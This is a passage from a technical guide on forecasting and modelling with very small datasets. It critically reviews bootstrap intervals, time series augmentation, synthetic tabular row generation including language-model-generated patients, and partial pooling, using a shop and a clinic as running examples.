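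With a few dozen observations, the first assumption fails because residuals tend to be smaller than the errors on new data. If the owner forecasts with 12 monthly averages, the errors on a new year have twice the variance of the residuals, as shown earlier in the discussion of training on a simple model's errors. With bell-curve noise, an interval simulated from these residuals would contain about 83% of future months instead of 95%. Chatfield (1998) notes in *Prediction Intervals* that, more generally, forecasts of new data are often less accurate than the fit to old data would suggest.

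A simple fix is to use predictive residuals, as *Bootstrap prediction inference of nonlinear autoregressive models* (2024) does to correct intervals that are too narrow in finite samples. The owner predicts each month from the averages of the other two years and keeps the errors. These errors have about an eighth more variance than the errors on a new year, so the interval covers about 96% of outcomes.

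More complicated models need another step, because the simulation treats their estimated parameters as exact. The methods in *Bootstrap prediction intervals for linear, nonlinear, and nonparametric autoregressions* allow for both future noise and estimation error. One way is to simulate a new past as well, refit the model to it, and forecast from the refitted model. None of these methods guarantees coverage with 36 months of data. The documentation of tsbootstrap, a software package, describes the coverage of its simulated intervals as approximate and not guaranteed in finite samples.

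On a trending series, the choice of model can matter more than the noise. If sales have grown by five units a month, a model that continues the trend forecasts 60 more units for month 48 than a model in which growth has stopped. Simulating from only one model ignores the possibility that the other is right. The owner can simulate from both in proportion to their AICc weights. If the weights are 57% and 43%, 5,700 of 10,000 futures would come from the first model and the rest from the second.

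### The maximum entropy bootstrap

Vinod's maximum entropy bootstrap avoids both blocks and a forecasting model. It changes the values in the series but keeps their ranking, so the best month stays the best month. Vinod and López-de-Lacalle illustrate it with the series 4, 12, 36, 20, 8:

1. Sort the values: 4, 8, 12, 20, 36.
2. Take the midpoints between neighbours: 6, 10, 16 and 28.
3. Extend the range at both ends by the average change between consecutive observations, here 15, which gives limits of −11 and 51.
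4. Give each of the five intervals between these points the same probability, and spread it evenly within the interval.
5. Draw five values from this distribution, adjust them so that the average stays right, and sort them. In the example they are 5.85, 6.70, 8.90, 10.70 and 23.95.
6. Put the smallest where the smallest original value was, the next smallest where the second was, and so on.

The new series is 5.85, 8.90, 23.95, 10.70, 6.70, with its peak still in third place. The term "maximum entropy" refers to step 4, which assumes as little as possible about the values between the observed ones. Unlike ordinary resampling, this method can produce values outside the observed range, though a lower limit of −11 makes no sense for sales.

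The method does not require stationarity, so the owner could apply it directly to 36 months of data with a trend and a Christmas peak, and every replicate would keep both. Vinod and López-de-Lacalle present this as its main advantage, but it is also its main weakness. Bergamelli and colleagues simulated 1,000 random walks of 100 points (series in which each value is the previous one plus noise), made one replicate of each, and calculated a standard test statistic on every walk and its replicate. The original statistic explained 94% of the variance in the replicated one, so the replicates were close to copies. When they used the bootstrap to test whether a series was a random walk, it rejected that hypothesis far too rarely.

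Bergamelli and colleagues attribute this problem to the perfect match in ranking, so they apply the method separately within blocks, which preserves the ranking only locally. The shop owner would then have to choose a block length again. Without the blocks, if sales rose over three years partly by chance, almost every replicate will rise too. Growth in a hundred replicates is therefore not evidence that sales will keep growing.

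## Enlarging a time series dataset with altered or generated series

The owner can train one neural network on all the resampled histories instead of fitting a model to each. Adding 99 altered copies of the shop's history increases the number of training examples from 24 to 2,400. But all the copies come from the same three years, so the network still learns about December from two Decembers. From the copies, it can only learn to ignore the kinds of changes the owner chose to make.

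### What each operation assumes

Cerqueira, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *Online Data Augmentation for Forecasting with Deep Learning*, define most of the operations in this table.

| Operation | What it does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise (jittering) | Adds a small random number to each month | Small changes in past sales should hardly change the forecast |
| Rescaling | Multiplies the history by a random factor | A larger or smaller shop would have the same pattern |
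| Magnitude warping | Multiplies the history by a factor that drifts smoothly | Slow rises and falls can happen at any time of year |
| Time warping | Stretches some periods and compresses others | The same pattern can run faster or slower |
| Mixing (TSMixup) | Takes a weighted average of segments from several series | A blend of real series behaves like a real one |
| DBA | Aligns several series, then averages them | The series share a shape but not its exact timing |
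| GRATIS | Simulates series from statistical models with random settings | Patterns common to many kinds of series will help with this one |

For the shop, jittering would be harmless but would add little to the weight penalty from ridge regression. Suppose a linear model forecasts sales y from inputs x with weights w, and the owner adds independent noise of variance τ² to every input. Averaged over many noisy copies, the squared error of one example becomes

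(y − w·x)² + τ² × (sum of squared weights)

Summed over 24 examples, the second term is a ridge penalty with λ = 24τ². If the owner scales the data to a variance of 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.14 gives a λ of about 0.5, the starting value suggested earlier for a small network. Noise added to the month being forecast averages out over many copies. For a neural network, the equivalence holds only approximately, and only when the noise is small.

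Rescaling a whole series often has no effect, because many programs divide each series by its mean before training, which makes a copy scaled to 105% identical to the original. Cerqueira and colleagues instead multiply each month by its own random factor, which amounts to adding noise that is larger in months with higher values.

Time warping would mislead the network because it shifts seasonal peaks. Suppose the shop sells 200 units in most months and 300 in December. Moving one December peak half a month earlier gives 250 units in both November and December, and moving it a full month earlier puts the whole peak in November. Because the distortion varies along the series, the peaks in a copy can be 11 or 13 months apart. A network trained on such copies learns to rely less on last December's sales when forecasting the next December. Time warping suits recordings in which the same event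 can take more or less time. Cerqueira and colleagues cite a study in which it improved activity recognition.

Mixing and dynamic time warping barycentric averaging (DBA) need several related series, such as sales of individual products or other branches. DBA matches each month in one series with a similar nearby month in another before averaging. If one branch sells 300 units in November and 200 in December, and another sells 200 and then 300, an ordinary average shows 250 in both months, while DBA keeps a single peak of about 300.

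GRATIS needs only the length of the shop's series and of its season. It mixes several autoregressions and draws their coefficients at random. The generated series vary widely, and many look nothing like shop sales.

The owner could also fit a statistical model to the 36 months and simulate new series from it. In *SynForecast*, Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) present a software library that does this with a choice of nine models, but they have not tested whether it improves forecasts. The method is somewhat circular, because a network trained on series simulated from an exponential smoothing model can at best learn to forecast as that model does, and the owner could use that model directly.

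### Pooling and transfer

Much of the later work builds on *Improving the Accuracy of Global Forecasting Models using Time Series Data Augmentation* (2020), in which Bandara, Hewamalage and colleagues trained an LSTM network on many series at once, using five datasets. They generated ten synthetic series for each real one, or 200 for each in the smallest dataset, which has only five series.

The researchers added the synthetic series in two ways. In pooling, the network trains on real and synthetic series together. In transfer, it trains on the synthetic series first, then gets a new output layer and trains on the real ones. In the second stage, they either retrained the whole network or froze the old layers and trained only the new one. They did not pool the GRATIS series because they expected such different data to harm the network.

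The table shows the average MASE. The transfer columns are for networks with one new output layer and all layers retrained. The last column gives the best result from exponential smoothing, ARIMA and Prophet, a statistical forecasting program.

| Dataset | Series | Network alone | Block bootstrap, pooled | DBA, pooled | DBA, transfer | GRATIS, transfer | Best statistical method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
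| Electricity demand, Australian states | 5 | 0.956 | 0.907 | 1.050 | 0.986 | 0.940 | 1.047 |
| Cash machine withdrawals | 111 | 0.800 | 0.805 | 0.795 | 0.797 | 0.793 | 0.850 |
| Monthly series from the NN3 competition | 111 | 0.947 | 0.963 | 0.946 | 0.950 | 0.955 | 0.894 |
| Household electricity, Australia | 299 | 0.818 | 0.827 | 0.809 | 0.799 | 0.824 | 0.904 |
| Household electricity, Portugal | 321 | 0.751 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.752 | 0.731 | 0.803 |

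On the dataset with five series, pooling bootstrapped copies cut the error by 5%, while DBA raised it by 10%, probably because it had so few series to average. On the larger datasets, no method in the table improved on the network alone by more than 3%. Bandara and colleagues conclude that pooling suits small datasets and transfer suits larger ones, though the evidence for pooling comes mostly from the five-series dataset.

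They also conclude that synthetic series similar to the real ones help more than diverse ones, but this depends heavily on the transfer method. When they froze the old layers and trained only new output layers, the GRATIS networks ranked well below the network alone. When they retrained all the layers, as in the table, GRATIS had a lower average error than DBA on three of the five datasets, although it still ranked slightly worse across all the individual series.

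To reduce the effect of randomness, the study takes the median of ten networks with different seeds as each forecast and averages each result over three sets of synthetic series. But it compares 20 augmented versions with one unaugmented network, so the best augmented version will look good partly by luck. That version was significantly better than the unaugmented network by percentage error, but not by MASE.

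The NN3 series are the most like the shop's, since they are monthly and have 51 to 126 observations. On them, exponential smoothing and ARIMA both had a lower average MASE than every network, whether or not it was trained on augmented data.

### Generic simulated series

The largest recent test is less encouraging. In *Does Synthetic Data Help?*, Cazaux, Ásgeirsson and Stefánsson (2026) carried out 4,218 training runs with five network designs on seven datasets of electricity, weather and traffic records. They simulated the synthetic series without fitting them to the real data. One type combined a seasonal pattern with a trend, and the others had sudden regime changes, very long-lasting correlations or bursts of volatility.

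With all the real data available, adding synthetic series increased the error in 67% of trials. The result depended mainly on the network. TimesNet improved in 26 of 39 combinations of dataset, horizon and amount of synthetic data, and iTransformer in 27 of 38. When the researchers added as much synthetic data as real data, the average squared error changed as follows:

| Network | Change in squared error |
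|---|---|
| TimesNet | −2.3% |
| iTransformer | −1.6% |
| SegRNN | +6.2% |
| PatchTST | +8.1% |
| DLinear, a linear model | +19.2% |

The 67% therefore partly reflects which networks the researchers chose. They suggest that TimesNet and iTransformer gained because they combine information across variables, such as temperature and humidity, and the synthetic series gave them more varied combinations to learn from. The shop has only one variable, so its owner may not get this benefit.

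The researchers then kept only 10% or 25% of the real training windows, the stretches of input and target values used as training examples. Synthetic data helped less often with these smaller sets, although it might be expected to help most there. Augmented training beat training on the same reduced data in 4 of 16 cases for TimesNet, 3 of 16 for iTransformer and at most one for each of the other networks. (The paper's abstract instead describes the 4 of 16 as cases that beat training on all the data.) One reason synthetic data helped less often may be that the researchers set its amount relative to the original dataset, so with 10% of the real data left, there were 5 to 20 synthetic windows for every real one.

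The paper's most striking result is that TimesNet, trained on 10% of the weather data plus synthetic series, beat the same network trained on all of the data, with a squared error of 0.2841 against 0.2850. That gap of 0.3% could easily be chance, because results typically varied by 0.4% between random seeds and the 0.2841 came from the best of three amounts of synthetic data. With 25% of the data the gap was 1.3%, which is less likely to be chance.

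Cazaux and colleagues found that every type of synthetic series raised the average error across the five networks, by between 10.5% for seasonal series and 17.0% for series with changes of regime. Training on synthetic data first and switching abruptly to real data was about 24% worse than mixing the two. The study used three seeds per setting but included no naive forecast.

### Methods that adapt or select the added data

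Other researchers report gains from synthetic series matched more closely to the data. Cerqueira and colleagues generate one altered copy of each real series in every training batch and discard it afterwards, so synthetic data never outnumber real data and the network never trains on the same copy twice. On 3,797 series from six datasets, they report that this method gave more accurate forecasts than either training without augmentation or generating all the copies beforehand.

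*Grasynda* (Amorim, Santos and colleagues, 2026) removes the trend and season, as in bagged exponential smoothing, and generates a new remainder. It sorts the original remainder's values into 25 groups of equal size, from lowest to highest, and counts how often each group follows each other group. Then it generates a sequence of groups with the same frequencies and draws a value from each. With the shop's 36 months, 14 groups would contain one month and 11 would contain two. After a month that is alone in its group, the method can only continue as the original series did, so it would mostly copy the original in runs of about three months. This is close to a block bootstrap with very short blocks.

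Grasynda's results also resemble the block bootstrap's. Across six datasets and three networks, Grasynda beat training without augmentation in 13 of 18 comparisons, and the bootstrap did so in 12. Even if the comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 13 to 5 about 10% of the time. Grasynda cut the average MASE by 2.3% for one network and 1.4% for another, but did not cut it for the third. Time warping had the worst record, beating no augmentation in only 6 of 18 comparisons. DBA more than doubled one network's error on monthly tourism series, from 1.198 to 2.545. All the networks beat seasonal naive on average, but Amorim and colleagues included no stronger statistical method and did not report seeds.

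In *ReAugment*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) augment the parts of the data where overfitting is most likely. They train four networks on different parts of the data and find the windows on which the networks' errors differ most. A generator then makes variants of those windows and is rewarded when the variants stay close to the original but make the networks' errors differ. On eight datasets, with only the first 10% or 20% of the training data, this cut squared error by 1.6% to 8.4%. The figures are averages over three runs, but the main comparison includes only other augmentation methods.

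*DAD4TS* (Suzuki, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gains. It uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data, to generate new windows while the forecasting network trains. A second model keeps the windows that seem to reduce validation error. The generator also uses features from pretrained forecasting models, so part of any gain may come from outside data.

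On monthly US health care employment, the method cut the error by 34.5% on average over eight networks. Most of the reduction came from older designs that had done very badly. A simple recurrent network's error fell from 1.32 to 0.454, while PatchTST's was 0.144 without synthetic data and 0.143 with it. Switching to PatchTST would therefore have reduced the error more than augmenting the recurrent network's data. Suzuki and colleagues used a single seed and did not compare against a naive or statistical forecast, so it is hard to tell how much of the smaller gains is noise.

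Three of these studies also tested plain added noise and found little benefit. In Amorim and colleagues' study, it beat training without augmentation in 9 of 18 comparisons. It lowered the squared error on one of Yuan and colleagues' eight datasets, from 0.470 to 0.469. Suzuki and colleagues added it to the remainder after removing trend and season, and the average error rose on three datasets and fell on three, by less than 4% each time. These results roughly fit the equivalence between added noise and a weight penalty, since networks in such comparisons usually have some regularisation already.

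### How small the "small" datasets are

The table gives rough counts of training windows for a small setting in each study, to show how far these studies are from the shop's situation. The counts for Yuan and Cazaux assume the usual split of a standard dataset of hourly transformer readings, with 12 months for training.

| Data | Setting | Training windows |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | 36 months, 12 inputs, 1 month ahead | 24 |
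| Suzuki and colleagues | 96 yearly values | 34 to 43 |
| Sprangers and colleagues | 300 monthly series of 36 months | 300 |
| Yuan and colleagues | 10% of a year of hourly readings | about 700 |
| Bandara and colleagues | 5 series of 313 weeks | about 725 |
| Cazaux and colleagues | 10% of a year of hourly readings | about 840 |
| Amorim and colleagues | 203 quarterly series | about 3,650 |

The windows also overlap, so they carry less information than the same number of separate windows would. But 10% of a year of hourly readings still covers 36 daily cycles, while the shop's data covers three yearly cycles.

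Of Suzuki and colleagues' six datasets, only the yearly one, a US consumer price index, has a few dozen windows from a single series. It is also the only one on which their method did worse on average than no augmentation, raising the error by 2.8% and helping in 44% of comparisons. The model that selects synthetic windows is trained on the second half of the validation data, which here covers only about ten years, so its choices must depend largely on chance. A competing method, AutoDA-Timeseries, cut the average error on the same series by 5.4%. Neither the 2.8% increase nor the 5.4% reduction is reliable, because the results come from one seed and from networks whose errors ranged from 0.34 to 4.7.

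Sprangers and colleagues, who work for the company that makes the SynForecast library, provide the best comparison of networks and statistical methods on series as long as the shop's, though they did not test altered copies. In each of 30 runs, they took 300 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition, kept the last 36 months before the test period, and forecast the next 18. Each network took 18 months as input and forecast 18, so each series supplied only one complete training window.

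| Method | Average MASE, 36 months of history |
|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing, chosen automatically | 1.152 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.393 |
| Boosted trees, best version | 1.410 |
| Neural network, best version | 1.496 |

One version of the network was trained on the real series, one only on simulated series, and one on simulated series and then adjusted on the real ones. Even the best of the three did worse than repeating last year's sales. The networks weren't tuned, so better training might narrow the gap.

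On the shortest monthly, quarterly and daily histories, training the network on about 1,000 simulated series gave errors 26% to 34% lower than training it on the real ones. Fine-tuning the network trained on simulated series with the few real observations then raised its error by 26% to 45%. With long histories, training on the real series was better by 7% to 17%.

The simulated series have to contain the main pattern in the real ones. On hourly data with strong daily cycles, the network trained on simulated series with almost no daily cycle did far worse than seasonal naive. Adding a daily cycle to the simulated series cut the error by 43% to 62%, though seasonal naive was still more accurate. If the owner uses simulated series, many of them should therefore have a sharp peak every 12 months.

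An owner who still wants to train a network on altered copies should probably use bootstrapped histories, and generate them separately at each step of the rolling-origin test from the months before that point. The test should also include the same network with a weight penalty and no copies. But most of the credible gains in these studies are below 10%, too small to detect reliably with the shop's 12 test forecasts, so the owner probably couldn't tell from the shop's own data whether the copies had helped.

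## Generating synthetic rows for small tables

Rows in a table have no order to preserve, so the clinic can generate synthetic patients more freely than the shop can generate synthetic months. Ordinary software can produce 10,000 synthetic patients from 40 real ones within minutes. The methods differ in what they assume about patients the clinic has never seen.

### How generators make a new patient

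SMOTE, the method in the earlier example of leakage, places a new patient on the line between two real ones. To make a new yes patient, the software

1. picks one of the 20 yes patients at random;
2. finds that patient's five nearest neighbours among the other 19;
3. picks one of the five at random;
4. moves a random share of the way from the patient to the neighbour, on all five predictors at once.

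Five neighbours out of 19 are more than a quarter of the group, so some will not be very similar. The new patients also vary less than the real ones, because a random point between two unrelated patients has only two thirds of the original variance and no new value can fall outside the observed range. If smoking is coded as 0 or 1, basic SMOTE can produce a patient with a value of 0.4. Researchers mostly use SMOTE when one outcome is rare, which isn't the clinic's problem.

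Mega-trend diffusion, a method from manufacturing research, can generate virtual samples outside the observed range. It calculates wider limits from the variance of the data, draws values at random between them, and gives values near the limits less weight. Ten patients with an average blood pressure of 140 and a standard deviation of 20 would typically range from about 109 to 171, and the usual formula widens this to about 97 to 183. But the widening shrinks as the sample grows and, for bell-shaped data, disappears at about 15 observations, so with 20 patients per outcome the clinic would usually get the observed range back. The basic version also draws each predictor separately, so it could give a 30-year-old a blood pressure typical of an 80-year-old.

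Another approach is to fit a probability distribution and draw from it. A joint bell curve for the five predictors has five averages, five variances and ten correlations, so 20 numbers must be estimated from the 20 patients in each outcome group. A Bayesian network reduces that number by linking each variable to only a few others. The software searches for the links that fit best, then draws the variables in sequence, for example a patient's age and then a blood pressure typical of that age. Sequential decision trees also generate one column at a time, with a tree for each column.

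CTGAN and TVAE use neural networks. In CTGAN, one network learns to turn random numbers into artificial patients that a second network, trained at the same time, can't tell from real ones. In TVAE, one network compresses each patient's record into a few numbers and another reconstructs the record from them. Feeding random numbers to the second network produces new patients. Both methods have far more weights than the clinic has patients, so they can overfit, as the networks described earlier can.

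### What a fitted generator can add

All of these generators learn from the 40 patients alone. Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026), in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, prove that rows from such a generator add nothing to what the sample reveals about the population. They measure this with Fisher information, which describes how precisely data can pin down an unknown quantity. The probability of getting a particular set of real and synthetic rows is

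P(real rows, given the population) × P(synthetic rows, given the real rows)

The generator used only the real rows, so the second factor does not depend on the population and cannot help anyone decide which population is more likely. This also applies to the bootstrap, which is a special case.

Suppose the 20 yes patients have an average blood pressure of 150, with a standard deviation of 20. The standard error of that average is 20/√20, or about 4.5. The clinic fits a bell curve to the 20 values, draws 10,000 new values from it and averages them. The usual formula gives a standard error of 20/√10,000 = 0.2, which is about 22 times too small, because the new values cluster around the average of the same 20 patients. The resulting 95% interval would contain the true average about 7% of the time.

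Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2023), in *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, derive the correction for an analysis of m synthetic rows from a generator fitted to n real ones:

correct standard error = reported standard error × √(1 + m/n)

With m = 10,000 and n = 20, the factor is 22.4. The study then simulated clinical datasets with variables such as age, disease stage and therapy, and tested for effects that did not exist. Tests on synthetic data found them far too often. The correction was not enough for CTGAN and TVAE, because it assumes that a generator's errors shrink as quickly with more data as those of a simple statistical model.

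Adding synthetic rows to the real ones doesn't improve the estimate of the average either. If the clinic adds 20 synthetic yes patients to its 20 real ones, the variance of the average rises by 25%, because the random draws add noise.

Synthetic rows can still improve predictions, since a model fitted to 40 patients seldom makes the best use of their data. Some of the improvement may come from the generator's assumptions. If the generator assumes that both outcome groups follow bell curves with the same spread and correlations, a logistic regression trained on unlimited synthetic rows gives the same predictions as linear discriminant analysis. The clinic could calculate those predictions from the 40 patients without generating any rows.

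The other source is smoothing. Adding rows can have the same effect as a penalty, as ridge regression shows. For a linear model with five predictors and every variable centred on zero, fitting with a ridge penalty λ gives exactly the same weights as adding five artificial patients and fitting without the penalty. Each artificial patient has a value of √λ on a different predictor, zeros on the others and an outcome of zero.

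*Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) reports a measured gain of this kind. A diffusion model trained on 0.1 nanoseconds of simulated molecular motion gave estimates as accurate as those from 0.25 to 0.5 nanoseconds of ordinary simulation. The error stopped falling after about 4 nanoseconds of synthetic data. The gain is consistent with Dale and colleagues' proof, which limits what the best possible analysis can extract from the data. Averages over a short simulation probably extract less than this limit, so a smoother estimate can be more accurate.

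### How many rows to add

Rows from a separate source can add information, but they also bring in that source's errors. Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2024), in *Scaling laws for learning with real and surrogate data*, work out the trade-off for estimating an average from n real and m outside rows. In units of the variance between patients, the squared error is

(m/(n+m))² × gap² + 1/(n+m)

where the gap is the difference between the two sources' true averages, in standard deviations. Suppose the clinic adds rows based on another hospital's patients, whose average blood pressure differs by 0.3 standard deviations. The table shows the error for the clinic's 20 yes patients.

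| Outside rows added | Error, all rows count equally | Error, best possible weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 8 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| 25 | 0.050 | 0.036 |
| 200 | 0.079 | 0.033 |
| Unlimited | 0.090 | 0.032 |

With equal weights, eight rows are best, and more than 25 are worse than none. With the right weighting, more rows always help. Jain and colleagues found that outside data can reduce error even when unrelated to the problem, because they pull noisy estimates towards a fixed point, as a ridge penalty does. But the right weight depends on the gap, which the clinic doesn't know, and choosing it by cross-validation on 40 patients is as unreliable as choosing λ that way.

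*Beyond Real Data* (Shidani, Farghly and colleagues, 2025) also derives an error curve that falls and then rises as synthetic rows are added. In its formula, ten times as many patients raise the best number of synthetic rows only about sixfold. The formula leaves out a constant, so it can't give the best number for 40 patients. The paper's experiments used images.

Shen, Liu and Shen (2023), in *Boosting Data Analytics with Synthetic Volume Expansion*, call the lowest point of the error curve the reflection point. On eight tables, the error either fell and then rose, or fell and levelled off. Their generators had the advantage of pretraining on related records, such as men's records for a table about women. They recommend finding the reflection point on a separate sample of real data, which the clinic can't spare.

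The ratio above which synthetic data increases the error also varies between problems. *The Effects of Synthetic Data and Label Distribution on Canola Branch Counting* (2026) tested 30 ratios of synthetic to real plant images for training a model. Seven synthetic images per real one reduced the error by 7.6%, but above about 22 the error was higher than with real images alone. That limit is almost 20 times the one in the blood pressure example.

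### The 2025 study of health data

Liu, El Kababji and colleagues (2025) report the most encouraging results for medical tables in *Synthetic Data Generation for Augmenting Small Samples*. They took 13 health datasets with at least 250,000 records each, drew samples of between 20 and 50,000 records, and enlarged each sample with rows generated by sequential trees, a Bayesian network, CTGAN or TVAE. They then trained boosted trees on the enlarged samples and tested them on held-out records. The AUC rose by more than 0.1 in some small samples, but rose less or fell in large ones.

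Adding synthetic rows helped more when the sample was small, the outcomes were balanced, the starting AUC was low, and the table had categorical variables with many possible values. Liu and colleagues turned these conditions into a formula for deciding whether to add rows, which was right 76% of the time on held-out datasets. For 40 patients with balanced outcomes and five numeric predictors, it recommends adding rows whenever the starting AUC is below about 0.88. A thousand more patients would lower that threshold by less than 0.01, so the recommendation depends almost entirely on the starting AUC. The simulations counted a sample as improved if any of the many amounts of synthetic data beat the original, so a sample was likely to count as improved by chance alone.

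They then tested the approach on seven small datasets, and the formula recommended adding rows to all of them. The last column shows the results of adding copies of real rows instead.

| Dataset | Cases | Starting AUC | Best AUC with synthetic rows | AUC with copied rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colposcopy images | 92 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Breast cancer, Coimbra | 116 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Breast cancer, Yugoslavia | 277 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
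| Hot flashes | 360 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Thoracic surgery | 470 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | 600 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Colorectal cancer, Denmark | 700 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.71 |

The AUC rose by 4% to 43%, and by 15.6% on average. No generator was consistently best. CTGAN was best on three datasets, and TVAE and the Bayesian network were each best on two. The best number of synthetic rows ranged from 25 to 11,534.

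These gains are probably too large. Liu and colleagues tried four generators and from 7 to a million synthetic rows, then reported the combination with the highest AUC on the same test folds. With 92 cases, an AUC has a standard error of at least 0.06, so the best of many attempts will usually look good. Their significance test gave p = 0.0078, the chance of seven heads in seven coin flips, but it doesn't account for choosing the best result.

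The largest percentage gain also started from an AUC of 0.51, which is about the same as guessing. Copied rows add no new information, but they raised the AUC by about 0.1 on three datasets. Boosted-tree programs usually require a minimum number of rows in each branch, so the copies may have allowed larger trees. If so, lowering that minimum could have had much the same effect.

Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to greater diversity in the training data. But by their own measure, the synthetic rows added almost no diversity on the surgery and Danish datasets, where the AUC still rose by 0.11 and 0.06. Their advice is for datasets of 100 to 3,000 cases, but the clinic has 40.

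### Comparisons with tuning and with no added rows

A later study by some of the same researchers, *Machine learning models for estimating counterfactuals* (Liu, Dankar and colleagues, 2026), compared added rows with tuned models for predicting remission in 437 children with Crohn's disease. The researchers tuned four ordinary models, including logistic regression, and also used the pretrained TabPFN.

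Without synthetic rows, the ordinary models had AUCs of 0.62 to 0.64 for the main outcome, and TabPFN had 0.65. The best combination with synthetic rows raised logistic regression from 0.62 to 0.68 and boosted trees from 0.62 to 0.67. TabPFN gained at most 0.02, and nothing on a second outcome. For logistic regression, the average gap between predicted and observed risk also fell from 14 to 8 percentage points. The researchers again chose the amount of synthetic data on the same folds they used to report results, so even these modest gains are somewhat overstated.

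Tests that fix the amount of synthetic data in advance give less favourable results. In *TabEBM*, Margeloiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) always added 500 synthetic rows to datasets cut to between 20 and 500 real ones. They ranked nine generators, along with training on real data alone, across six types of model. Real data alone had an average rank of 3.3 out of ten, where 1 is best. SMOTE was only slightly better at 3.0, and TVAE, CTGAN and four other generators ranked between 6.4 and 8.9.

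Synthetic rows could reduce accuracy substantially. On a dataset of steel faults cut to 50 rows, with ten of them used only to decide when to stop training, accuracy averaged over the two outcomes was 75% with real data, 66% with SMOTE, and 64% with either CTGAN or TVAE.

TabEBM, the researchers' own method, had the best average rank, 1.2, and reached 80% on the steel data. For each outcome, it uses TabPFN to score how much a point resembles the real cases rather than artificial points placed far away. It then generates rows by moving random starting points towards higher scores. TabPFN was trained on simulated tables, so TabEBM brings in information from outside the sample. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) argues that, in general, synthetic data is useful only if the process that generates it includes some outside signal about the real world.

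### Asking a language model for patients

Language models can supply such a signal, because their training text includes a great deal about age, blood pressure and disease. Seedat, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Curated LLM*, built a method called CLLM on this idea. For the clinic it would work as follows:

1. Write a prompt that describes the task, explains each column, lists the 40 patients with their outcomes, and asks for varied, realistic new ones.
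2. Train boosted trees on the 40 real patients and record their prediction for each generated patient after every training round.
3. Discard generated patients whose stated outcome the trees consistently consider unlikely, with an average probability below 20%.
4. Train the final model on the remaining generated patients.

Seedat and colleagues tested this on seven datasets cut to 20, 40, 100 or 200 cases, with equal numbers of each outcome. The 40-case version matches the clinic's table. The figures below are AUCs averaged over the seven datasets and four types of model.

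| Training data | All generated rows | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 40 real cases only | 0.707 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.681 | 0.727 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.660 | 0.707 |
| SMOTE | 0.690 | 0.694 |
| CTGAN | 0.656 | 0.700 |
| TVAE | 0.640 | 0.695 |

Models trained only on unfiltered rows from SMOTE, CTGAN, TVAE or any of three other generators did worse on every dataset than models trained on the 40 real cases. The same was true with 20 real cases. Training on generated rows alone is a harsher test than adding them to the real ones, but the filter partly offsets this because it uses the real cases.

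Filtered rows from GPT-4 gave a higher AUC than the real cases on six of the seven datasets. On the seventh, a public dataset on income, the unfiltered rows gave an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. Filtering raised it to 0.74, still below the 0.79 from 40 real cases. The AUC tended to fall as the share of discarded rows rose, so a high share was a useful warning sign.

GPT-4's training data might have included public datasets, so Seedat and colleagues also tested four medical datasets that researchers need permission to obtain. On those, the filtered rows improved the AUC by 0.02 to 0.03 at 40 cases. A clinic with 40 patients couldn't measure a gain that small, because the standard error of its AUC is about 0.07. GPT-3.5 gave no average gain, so the benefit depends heavily on the language model. Newer models may do better than GPT-4, which dates from 2023.

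Describing the columns in the prompt makes the synthetic rows more useful. On Brazilian Covid records with 20 cases, GPT-4's unfiltered rows gave an AUC of 0.74 when the prompt explained the columns and 0.66 when it contained only the numbers. With the explanations but only one real patient in the prompt, CLLM reached 0.70, compared with 0.685 for models trained on 20 real patients. Much of the gain therefore comes from what the language model learned from other data.

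If the clinic tries this, it should generate and filter the rows separately inside each cross-validation fold, set the number of rows in advance, and compare the result with ridge regression on the same folds. It also needs permission to send patient records to an outside company. Seedat and colleagues used a service whose terms prohibited storing the medical data or having people review it.

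## Using data from elsewhere: related series and pretrained models

If the shop is part of a chain, its owner can also use sales records from the other branches. Similarly, the clinic can use results from other hospitals. These records contain new information, unlike resampled or generated data, but the forecaster has to decide how much of it applies to the shop or clinic.

### Partial pooling

Suppose the owner wants to estimate the shop's typical monthly sales. The shop's own average over n months has an error variance of s²/n, where s² is the variance of monthly sales within a shop. The chain's average is more precise, but it misses this shop's true level with variance t², the variance between shops. The best combination weights each figure by the inverse of its error variance, which gives the shop's own average a weight of

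n / (n + s²/t²)

and the chain's average the rest. Statisticians call this partial pooling. If s² is 12 times t², the shop's own average gets a weight of 0.75 after 36 months and 0.5 after 12. For a shop that has averaged 220 units a month in a chain that averages 180, the estimate is 210 after 36 months and 200 after 12. The pooled estimate is as precise as the shop's own average over 48 months, so the other branches are worth an extra year of data.

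Partial pooling hardly improves a forecast based on the overall average, because noise in the coming month accounts for most of the error. It helps much more with the seasonal pattern, because each monthly average uses only three observations. If the same ratio of 12 applies, the shop's own December average gets a weight of 0.2, and the expected squared error of next December's forecast falls by 20%, from 1.33s² to 1.07s².

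The formula assumes that months are independent. If neighbouring months have a correlation of 0.6, 36 months carry about as much information as nine independent ones, and the weight on the shop's own average falls from 0.75 to 0.43. The owner also has to estimate t², which is hard with few branches. With five branches and 36 independent months each, there is a 9% chance that the branch averages differ by no more than noise alone would produce. The data would then suggest that all the branches have the same typical sales.

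The clinic can do partial pooling with a small change to ridge regression. If another hospital has published a model with the same predictors, the clinic can pull each weight towards the published one instead of towards zero, with the penalty λ corresponding to s²/t². The fitted model then departs from the published one only where the data from the clinic's own 40 patients clearly differ from it.

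### One network trained on many series

The owner can also divide each branch's sales by that branch's mean, then pool them to train a single network. With 36 months of sales from each of fifty branches, the network with 113 weights described earlier would have 1,200 training examples instead of 24. Pooling this way assumes that the same rule connects past and future sales in every branch.

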